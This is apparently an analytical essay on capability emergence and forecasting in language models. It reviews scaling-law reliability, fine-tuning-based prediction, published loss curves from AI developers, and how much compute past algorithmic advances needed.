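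To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers compared the first saved copy from each run that could do the task with the copy just before it, which could not. They then ran the earlier copy using the later copy's attention weights in 16 of its attention heads. This closed most of the gap between the two copies in the probability of the right answer. Much of what the earlier copy lacked was therefore information about where to attend.

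The swap was between neighbouring saved copies, which were mostly 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart. The result shows that attention was the last part the skill needed, but other parts may have developed gradually beforehand. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the improvement. In the largest models, the heads chosen for different prompts of the copying task overlapped by 23 per cent on average, against about 5 per cent expected by chance, which suggests a partly shared mechanism.

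To study why attention patterns are hard to find, the team trained small transformers on artificial tasks where the right pattern was known. In one, each output bit depended on whether the sum of certain input bits was odd or even. With 8 input bits, the models learned every version of the task. With 32, they failed to learn almost all but the simplest versions within 10,000 steps. In another task, the models had to update each cell in a row using only its immediate neighbours. With 512 cells in a row, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, the models began improving after only about 100 steps, which showed that finding the relevant inputs was much harder than computing the answer from them.

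Adding attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. Adding layers did not always help, and transformers with 8 or 12 layers failed at a version of the first task that a single layer could solve. MLP-Mixer, a design that replaces attention with a learned way of combining positions, mastered the first task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the second. A better design can therefore provide some of the benefits of scale, at least on a toy problem.

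The ten runs at each size come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), whose analysis makes training look less random. Average scores on standard benchmarks were similar across seeds, apart from two unstable runs at 410 million parameters, and the main phases of learning came at about the same time in every run. Agreement between runs on individual questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, as one would expect if chance affects individual skills more than the total. The seeds also changed how the training text was arranged, so the results cannot separate the effect of the starting parameters from that of the data.

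### A less convincing phase transition

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* makes a broader claim with less evidence. Its experiment trained one 3.6-million-parameter design, using five random seeds, to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. The paper reports that the model switched abruptly from producing fragments to producing words around steps 230 to 250.

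The pattern in the paper's main statistic can appear without any reorganisation. The paper divides the generated text into windows of 21 words, counts the correct and incorrect words in each, and divides the variance of each count by its mean. It treats a reversal in these ratios as the sign of a phase transition. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As a model goes from mostly wrong to mostly right, the first ratio must therefore fall from near 1 and the second rise towards 1, whether learning is sudden or gradual.

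The average length of correct words is more informative. It rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters along an S-shaped curve. But the growth in correct vocabulary, which the paper links to the same event, was spread over steps 250 to 400. The paper also uses "steps" and "epochs" (full passes through the data) interchangeably, and describes its text generation as both random and greedy (always picking the most likely character). The results show that a small model improved faster at some times than at others, but they are much weaker evidence of an abrupt internal change than the interventions on attention heads.

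### Could many small runs replace one large run?

If scale raises the chance of acquiring a skill, a developer could train many small models and look for the ones that acquire it. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) gives this idea a theoretical basis. It studies a problem like finding which few of many switches control a light, when the position of any single switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on. For 3 switches out of 100, there are 161,700 possible combinations. The paper proves that standard training can fail unless the network is large enough, trains for long enough, has enough data or gets lucky, and that more of one resource can make up for less of another. A wide network works partly as a parallel search, because each of its neurons starts from a different random guess. Training many narrow networks also increases the number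 of guesses.

Small runs can be a better choice than large ones even when each rarely succeeds, because many can be tried. If each run independently has a chance q of producing a skill, the chance that at least one of m runs produces it is 1 − (1 − q)^m.

| Chance of success per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
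| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A thousand training runs at a thousandth of the size use about as much compute as one large run. They would give a developer a good chance of seeing a skill that only one small model in a thousand acquires. One small run that fails to produce a skill is therefore weak evidence about whether the skill is possible at that size.

The main danger is the case in the bottom row, where a model is below the minimum capacity and no number of runs will help. A developer who sees only failures cannot tell whether the chance of success is zero or just very small. Nobody knows where the minimum lies for the abilities that matter most in frontier models. Zhao and colleagues located it for addition and counting, while Baherwani and colleagues tested only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Neither team compared a large run with a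 batch of small runs that used the same total compute.

A developer would also have to recognise success. It is easy to check a thousand models for 40-digit addition, but much harder to check them for an ability nobody has thought of. With enough models and tests, some models will score well by luck, so each promising result needs a second test on new questions.

Abilities that combine several skills are also hard to discover in small runs. Suppose that a task requires ten skills, and that a small model has an independent 10 per cent chance of learning each one. A hundred runs would almost certainly produce every skill at least once, but only one run in ten billion would produce all ten together. A large model that learns each skill 99 per cent of the time would have all ten in about nine runs out of ten. Real skills are unlikely to be independent, and a developer could improve the odds by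 changing the training data or the design. Even so, small runs could show that each skill is learnable without ever showing the skills working together.

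## Can a large model's abilities be forecast from small ones?

A developer planning a large training run can use small models to forecast the large model's loss and its scores on particular tests. Forecasts of loss are reliable enough that developers base expensive runs on them, as the team behind Chinchilla did, but forecasts of scores often fail. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by the OpenAI team behind that model, quotes one member as saying that test loss is predictable, and that lower loss brings greater intelligence "in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

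Part of the difference is statistical. Loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, so random errors mostly cancel out. A test may have only 500 questions, and a model that can answer half of such questions will typically score about 2 percentage points above or below 50 per cent by chance. That is enough to hide a real difference between two small models of similar size.

Multiple-choice scores also depend on probabilities that a scaling law for loss doesn't predict. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong option 0.08, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. Its loss on the right answer has fallen from 2.3 to 1.6, but it now gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options too.

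### How often scores follow a simple trend

For *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Cho and their colleague Michael Hu went back to 46 tasks from an earlier project that had trained transformers of several sizes on several collections of text. They checked whether scores on each task followed a commonly used formula:

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

A researcher fits a, b and c on small models, then puts in the loss expected of a large model to predict its score. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 per cent) improved smoothly enough to fit this pattern closely. On the other 28, scores changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, stayed flat and then rose steeply, or fell as loss improved.

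The pattern for a given task could also change from one project to another. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project, which trained models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first project but followed a clean trend in the second. The two projects used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's models showed no trend, but only because their losses were too close together. The researchers excluded another of the ten tasks, a test of social common sense called SIQA, from their analysis because the first project's testing software contained wrong answers for it.

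These cases suggest that better experiments would make some of the irregular tasks predictable. The 39 per cent figure is the share of tasks that fit one family of curves in one set of experiments, not a success rate for forecasts. A task on which performance rises steeply after a flat stretch counts as a failure even if another formula could describe it. But a researcher who assumed that a new task would follow the standard formula would have been wrong more often than right.

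### Predicting from loss instead of compute

Many researchers now forecast scores in two steps. A scaling law converts the planned compute into an expected loss, and a second curve, fitted on smaller models, converts that loss into a score. The second step is easier than going straight from compute to a score because loss reflects the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. In experiments by Du and colleagues, models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. Researchers can therefore trace much of the second curve using copies of one model saved during training.

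In the two-step method, however, an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score, and it grows where the second curve is steep. Fitting accuracy directly to compute avoids this, and it has extrapolated better than the two-step method on models of up to 17 billion parameters. Neither method helps with a task on which every available model still scores at chance.

The two-step method also assumes that a model's loss predicts its abilities. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in 2025. According to Lourie and colleagues' summary, models with the same loss had the same capabilities as long as they were pretrained on the same data, even when they differed in size, hyperparameters, architecture or how text was split into tokens. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence.

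A researcher can therefore compare two network designs by loss alone, without knowing which skills will improve, as long as the better design still has the lower loss at larger scale.

The correspondence breaks when the training data changes, because loss is an average over many kinds of text. On a test set that is 80 per cent ordinary prose and 20 per cent code, one model might have a loss of 2.0 on the prose and 1.0 on the code, while another, trained on more code, has 2.1 and 0.6. Both average 1.8, but the second is much better at programming. If both had learned from the same data, they would probably have acquired skills in a similar order, and the average would have been a good guide to the abilities of each.

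*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* gives a real example, using models trained on two well-known text collections, C4 and RedPajama. The table shows which collection seemed to produce more capable models at a given loss.

| Task | Loss measured on web text | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | No difference | C4 |
| CoQA (answering questions in a conversation) | RedPajama | C4 |

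Both columns use the same model answers and differ only in the text used to measure loss. The results probably differ because RedPajama includes source code, while C4's filters removed most of it. Models trained on C4 are therefore worse at predicting code than their level of English would suggest, so comparing models at equal loss on code matches them with RedPajama models that are weaker at English. Developers often change their training data, so a curve from loss to ability fitted to last year's models may not apply to this year's.

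### Fine-tuning small models to reveal an ability early

The hardest forecast concerns a task on which every existing model is still at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some information out of such models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. When the team did this, scores began to rise at a higher loss, that is, in weaker models, and the more examples they used, the earlier the rise began. They used this shift to estimate when larger models would manage the task without fine-tuning:

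1. Save copies of a small model at many points in its training, so that the copies have different losses.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different numbers of examples of the task, from a few hundred upwards.
3. For each number of examples, find the loss at which scores start to rise above chance.
4. Fit a curve to these starting points and extend it down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt.

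In step 3, the score is A × max(E − loss, 0) + B. It stays at B while the loss is above E, and rises in a straight line once the loss falls below it. In step 4, the threshold E depends on the number of examples D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues fitted these formulas to an open model with 3 billion parameters, then checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks they tried, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the best copies of the small model to test how far ahead they could predict.

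| Benchmark | Skill | Furthest successful forecast, in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

A forecast four times ahead in compute is useful, but it falls far short of the thousandfold gap that defines a small-scale experiment. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year, so such a forecast gives roughly a year's warning. The margin for error is also wide. Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about the size of these models, would need around six times more compute to reduce its loss by 0.1. A forecast could therefore count as correct even if its estimate of the required compute were off by more than the fourfold gap it was meant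 to cover. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1, but on GSM8K one failed forecast fell between two successful ones.

Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a harder problem, a set of programming tasks called APPS. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of them. They predicted that scores would start to rise at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained a Llama 2 model of that size, so the prediction has not been tested.

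Forecasting is much easier once small models have begun to succeed. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but those models could already do some of the tasks. Snell and colleagues contrast this with their fine-tuning method, which forecasts across a fourfold increase in compute from models that cannot yet do the task. Their method predicts only when scores will begin to rise, not how high they will go.

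It also requires a researcher to know which ability to look for and to have a few hundred examples of it. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Howe's more recent method needs no fine-tuning because it looks for warning signs inside the model. So far it has predicted only one skill, in two-layer models.

### Fitting trends across public models

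Training a series of models for every forecast is expensive. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided it by fitting one scaling law to about 100 models that other developers had already released. A direct plot of their scores against compute would be messy, because some developers get much more out of a given amount of compute than others. But models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying numbers can summarise most of the differences between them. With a single such number, called "ability" here, the method looks like this:

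ability = r × log(compute) + s

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w × ability + v))

The constants r and s differ between model families and represent how efficiently each developer turns compute into ability. The constants w and v depend on the task and are the same for every family.

The second formula describes an S-shaped curve, which can look like a sudden jump even when ability rises steadily. With suitable constants, equal steps in ability take the score from 1 per cent to 3, 7, 17, 35 and 60 per cent. A forecaster who can tell the first few scores apart can estimate the rest of the curve. Ruan reports that several supposedly emergent abilities followed such curves and were predictable from small models. The approach also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, and how much future models would gain from prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

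The GPT-4 result is limited as a forecast because it relied on GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks, which were available only after the model was trained. The method is also of limited help with a new kind of training, since it needs several models from a family to estimate how efficiently that family uses compute. It also depends on large-scale training, because many of the public models it uses were expensive to train.

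A similar analysis from 2026 shows how quickly such fits can go out of date. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. They have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying base model and used it to predict the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

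Loss and release date together explained 90 per cent of the variation in the scores. But at the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models were improving overall. Much of that rise probably came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. A forecast based only on loss, using a curve fitted in 2025, would have been about 7 points too low after a year.

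### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders could study the link between loss and ability only in public models, because the leading companies rarely disclosed their models' losses. Pachocki then published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the company's own codebase. According to *GPT 4.5*, that model's team considered the codebase their best held-out data because they could be sure it had never been on the internet.

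The post also linked levels of loss to abilities. The figures below come from a Chinese news summary, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), with the corresponding perplexities added.

| Loss on OpenAI's codebase | Perplexity | Ability linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
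| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 2.0 | New abilities, not yet known |

Most of the recent fall in loss happened within a year. Cotra and Denain of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The sevenfold ratio is uncertain because the fit has four adjustable numbers and at most 13 data points. METR's estimates of the ratio range from four to ten depending on the method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

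The slower rate is an average of two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. So in early 2026, progress on this measure went from almost none to rapid.

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less noticeable, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so the curves do not show which company has the lower loss.

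### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR's report for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and released a model, code-named Spud, in about March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The next big step, GPT-6.2, came five or six months later, which would be long enough for another large training run on computing capacity that had built up in the meantime.

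A rough calculation supports this. If OpenAI's loss had fallen at a steady rate from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in November 2026, it would have fallen about 0.04 a year. That is less than twice the slower of METR's two rates, so a long delay followed by a rapid recovery could produce much of the bend. The difference between the two companies' curves also fits, because a developer whose pretraining had not stalled would have less to catch up on. But a delay at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster.

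Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. The test text is code, and developers have been putting more code into their training data, so loss on code could fall faster than loss on other text. OpenAI also concedes that it has little test data. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact, though he considers it possible. Ivanov's results are some evidence against an artefact, since they barely changed when he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. However, he studied open models and a different question, which was how fast ability rises at a given loss. To settle whether the bend is an artefact, someone would have to test OpenAI's own models on other text.

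OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, which may also have distorted the trend. A token that holds more text is harder to predict, so loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. If tokens became 5 per cent longer, a loss of 0.91 would rise to about 0.96, hiding two years of progress at the slower rate. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could account for part of the flat stretch before 2026. It cannot explain the sharp fall two years after it was made.

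The remaining possibility is that pretraining research really has sped up. Pachocki writes in the post that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, which could speed up the research. If it has sped up, we might expect the models' abilities to have started improving faster at the same time. Techkoll reports that METR found no such acceleration in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own index.

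In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a reason. Benchmark scores depend on how well a model predicts text and how well it works through a problem in a long output. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly at working through problems before 2026 and more at predicting text since. Overall scores could then have risen steadily even though neither ability did. METR describes the note as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports.

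The catch-up account explains the most with the fewest assumptions, at least for OpenAI, but it is compatible with some real acceleration. The published curves cannot separate catch-up from acceleration because they plot loss against time. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures as proof that pretraining still brings gains, but would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That plot would show whether the recent models have lower loss because OpenAI used more compute or because it found better methods, and only better methods could have come from small experiments.

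### Surprising abilities and better compression

Pachocki argues that the abilities hardest to foresee come mostly from better prediction during pretraining. He describes this as training a better compressor, because prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. If a model gives a token probability p, an ideal compression program using that model stores the token in −log₂(p) bits. A loss of 0.99 nats per token is therefore about 1.43 bits, and a loss of 0.76 is about 1.10. To save those bits, a model has to find regularities in the text that weaker models miss, and only something that works like understanding can capture some of the regularities in code or mathematical arguments.

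OpenAI's history only partly supports Pachocki. Its models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their loss barely changed, and Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning raised Anthropic's capability scores with almost no effect on loss. Pachocki answers that later training draws out abilities the base model already has. The table of loss levels can't settle the disagreement, because the models with the lowest losses also had the most reinforcement learning. OpenAI also matched the abilities to the losses after seeing both.

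He accepts that the link can't yet be used to forecast abilities. By his account, models with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 will have new abilities, but nobody knows what they will be, and no tests for them exist. He also points out that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text. If it were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only about an eighth. At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in roughly five to six months.

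## Were past advances found in small experiments?

Researchers usually report the size of their experiments when they publish a new training method, so others can check how much computing they used. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) did this for 36 improvements to pretraining.

### What it cost to develop 36 methods

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He began with two open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, because their developers had described the training in detail. He listed the pretraining methods behind these models and their predecessors, and found the paper that introduced each method. For each paper, he added up the compute used to train every model, including ablations, which are runs that leave out one component to see whether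 it matters. He also recorded the speed of the hardware.

Barnett calculated that the Transformer took a total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Together, those chips were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100, the Nvidia chip he uses for comparison. The table groups all 36 methods by total FLOP.

| Total compute in the paper (FLOP) | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | Several ways of spreading training across chips |
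| Under 10^20 | 5 | The Transformer, a standard way of splitting text into tokens |
| 10^20 to 10^21 | 4 | FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention |
| 10^21 to 10^22 | 6 | Removing duplicate lines from the training text |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | 5 | Training a model to fill in a missing passage |
| Over 10^23 | 7 | Chinchilla's scaling laws, predicting several tokens ahead |

Most of the nine negligible entries are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Their inventors knew the results would be mathematically identical, so they did not have to train a model to the end. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Work on one method for spreading training across chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

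Each total covers a whole paper, so no single run in a paper can have used more compute than its total. At least 29 of the 36 methods therefore came from runs below 10^23 FLOP, the threshold for a small-scale experiment when a frontier run takes 10^26 FLOP. All the experiments in the catalogue together used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 2 per cent of a single frontier run.

However, the compute used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding entries with negligible compute, and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. Barnett sums this up as a doubling every year. The price of computing fell only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers also spent more money.

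The experiments behind new methods may not have needed to grow. Barnett found that teams with faster hardware ran larger experiments, and a team with a big cluster has little reason to use less compute. The compute used to train notable models grew more than fourfold a year, faster than the compute used in these experiments, so the experiments were getting smaller relative to the largest runs of their day.

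### How many methods would have survived a cap?

Barnett then asked how many of these methods researchers could have developed with limited computing. They could have developed about half with total compute capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. GPT-2 took on the order of 10^21 FLOP, and the work in 19 of the 36 papers took 1.4 × 10^21 or less. They could also have developed about half with hardware capped at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

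Each cap allows about half of the methods, but the two halves differ. For example, a team could develop software for spreading a model over hundreds of chips under the compute cap, because testing it takes few operations, but not under the eight-chip cap. Based on Barnett's table, about a third of the methods fit under both caps.

The negligible entries also raise the share of methods that fit under the compute cap. Only 10 of the other 27 methods (37 per cent) fit under it. The share under the hardware cap is less certain because 13 entries have no hardware estimate, and 10 of those used more than 10^22 FLOP.

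However, the calculation assumes that researchers under a cap would have run the same experiments. They could instead have trained smaller models, stopped unpromising runs early or waited longer. Eight H100s at full speed perform about 2 × 10^22 operations in a month.

### The first runs of three major methods

A count of methods can understate the importance of the few that matter most. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for the research group Epoch AI, that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". His examples include the Transformer and multi-query attention, and he places mixture-of-experts among the methods that work best at scale. One reply is that inventors first got all three to work in runs of at most about 10^19 FLOP, which an H100 GPU at full speed could do in just under three hours.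 The original papers give enough detail to check this claim.

Before 2017, the leading translation networks were mostly recurrent: they processed a sentence one token at a time, and each step depended on the previous one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a network that relied on attention instead and could process all the tokens of a training sentence at once. The smaller version trained for 12 hours on eight chips, using 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and beat every published system at translating English into German, including systems that combined several models. Achieving the same for English to French required a larger version, which took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train.

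These runs were not small for 2017. The rival systems in the paper's comparison used about 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, so the larger Transformer used about a fiftieth as much compute as the most compute-intensive rival. That is well short of the thousandfold gap that defines a small-scale experiment. Inventing the Transformer and seeing its advantage in translation took little compute by today's standards, but nobody predicted what it would eventually do. Vaswani and colleagues planned to extend it to images, audio and video, and did not forecast general-purpose chatbots.

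A mixture-of-experts network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that picks a few of them for each token. Developers can add experts, and therefore parameters, with hardly any extra computation per token. The idea dates from 1991. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) put a mixture-of-experts layer inside an LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, and had the gate pick 4 of up to 4,096 experts.

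That model trained for about 15 hours on 16 chips, or 6 × 10^17 FLOP. After ten passes through the data, its perplexity was 34.1, against 34.7 for the best earlier model, which had used over ten times more compute by that point. The small runs also helped the team fix a fault in the gate, which tended to send tokens to the same few experts. Those experts then learned faster and received even more tokens. In a model with 256 experts, a penalty for uneven use reduced perplexity from 39.8 to about 35.6.

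Yet scale was part of the reason the idea took so long to work. Shazeer and colleagues attribute earlier disappointing results partly to datasets too small to make use of so many parameters. Their results fit this explanation, since adding experts cut perplexity by up to 24 per cent on a dataset of about a billion words and 39 per cent on one of 100 billion. They expected the method to keep working in larger models, and said it should be possible to train a trillion-parameter model with more hardware.

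Multi-query attention lets a trained model generate text faster. Normally, each attention head stores a key and a value for every token so far. The key is used to compute how relevant the token is, and the value is the information to pass on. To generate one more token, the chip has to fetch all the keys and values from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. In *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019), all the heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the stored data eight times smaller in a model with eight heads.

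Shazeer worked out the benefit on paper. Ignoring constant factors, the amount of memory access per arithmetic operation is:

ordinary attention: n/d + 1/b

multi-query attention: n/(d × h) + 1/d + 1/b

Here n is the length of the text, d the width of the network, h the number of heads and b the number of texts the model generates at once. A large run wasn't needed to predict that the term n/d becomes the main problem for long texts, or that sharing keys and values divides it by h.

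Shazeer tested multi-query attention on a translation model with 211 million parameters. It cut the time to generate each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, and the translations were almost as good. Josephson later reported that the method brings minimal benefit at small scale, but his experiment, on a model of similar size, measured pretraining loss, which the method was never meant to improve.

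The table compares the cheapest run that showed each method's benefit with the largest run in the same paper. The figures for multi-query attention use the six-times rule, and the largest mixture-of-experts figure uses the chip speed that Vaswani and colleagues assumed.

| Method | Cheapest convincing run (FLOP) | Largest run in the paper (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3.3 × 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
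| Mixture-of-experts | 6 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^20 |
| Multi-query attention | 8 × 10^18 | 1 × 10^19 |

The reply to Josephson is right that the first working versions came from small experiments, though the papers that introduced the Transformer and mixture-of-experts also included larger runs. Josephson may still be right that such methods bring larger gains in larger models, because a method that is easy to find in a small run can still help most in a large one.

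### Abilities that people first noticed in large models

Large runs played a bigger role in the history of in-context learning. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, could already pick up a task from its prompt, but did it badly. It scored 4 per cent on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) noted in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that loss had fallen smoothly as models grew, and reasoned that in-context learning might improve in the same way. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to test this.

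GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, and GPT-3 scored 85 when given examples in the prompt. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size, and the gain from adding examples to the prompt often grew too.

Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3's method as GPT-2's approach with more parameters, more data and longer training. They also predicted the general improvement from smaller models, but not which tasks GPT-3 would be able to do. Researchers needed scale to see few-shot learning work well enough to be useful.

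Later researchers reproduced in-context learning in small experiments. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) created a small artificial dataset on which both transformers and LSTMs learned from examples in the prompt. Larger models did this better than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, an exception to the pattern Du and colleagues found. LSTMs are much older than GPT-3, so someone could probably have found a simple form of the ability years earlier. But Xie and colleagues, like the team that studied induction heads, knew what to look for because larger models had already shown the ability.

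In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples in the prompt include the working as well as the answer, and the model then writes out its own working. GPT-3 users came across a version of this in July 2020. The model failed at most simple multiplication problems, but could solve some when a user set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. A commenter on an early forum post about such experiments, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, recalled almost giving up several times while looking for the right prompts.

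These users made the discovery by typing prompts into GPT-3, without training anything, but this was possible only because OpenAI had already used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train the model. Some discoveries may therefore require access to a large model without requiring the discoverer to run a large experiment.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of prompting systematically in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the largest PaLM model more than doubled its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The benefit disappeared when the researchers had a model write a row of dots in place of the working, or put the working after the answer. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary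 prompts.

A team that tried these prompts only on small models would have rejected the method. Yet small models can benefit from writing out their working if they are trained to. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters to write out long addition column by column, including the carried digits. Above a certain size, the models learned to add numbers of up to eight digits. They also had some success with nine and ten digits, which they had not seen in training. Models trained only on the answers failed at every size.

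The basic method therefore worked in models with at most a billion parameters. Researchers needed larger models to see that a prompt alone could be enough, and prompting small models would have led them to the wrong prediction. As in Snell and colleagues' work, fine-tuning brought out an ability that prompting did not yet reveal.

### What the published record leaves out

Barnett's catalogue contains only published methods that developers adopted, so it leaves out the compute researchers spend on failed ideas and on early runs that never appear in a paper. This omission hardly matters for the methods that took the least compute. If the Transformer's inventors had tried a hundred ideas, each using the same amount of compute, the total would have been 4 × 10^21 FLOP, still a tiny fraction of a frontier run. For the entry that used the most compute, which trains a model to predict several tokens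 ahead, a hundred attempts would have taken almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Barnett points out that his totals can also overstate the compute needed, since researchers could have used theirs more efficiently.

Developers often come to trust a method because of work beyond its first experiments. Barnett's compute figure for the Chinchilla paper is about 10^23 FLOP, but training Chinchilla itself took nearly six times as much, so he must have left out the run that confirmed the forecast. DeepSeek repeated the original team's experiments on filling in missing passages, using about 30 per cent more compute. Trust in the Transformer also grew gradually, as developers went from language models with 100 million parameters to ones with 17 billion before OpenAI trained GPT-3.

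Multi-query attention went through a similar process. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) showed how to convert existing models to it using 5 per cent of their original pretraining compute. The paper also introduced a compromise, used in Llama 3, in which small groups of heads share keys and values. The compromise keeps most of multi-query attention's speed and loses less quality. Barnett's catalogue includes this refinement but not Shazeer's original paper. It also includes DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts but not the 2017 version. He puts DeepSeek's version at 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, hundreds of times more than the largest run in the 2017 paper.

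All this is good evidence that small experiments are not enough on their own, but much weaker evidence against the middle view, in which researchers find a method in small runs and confirm it in larger ones.

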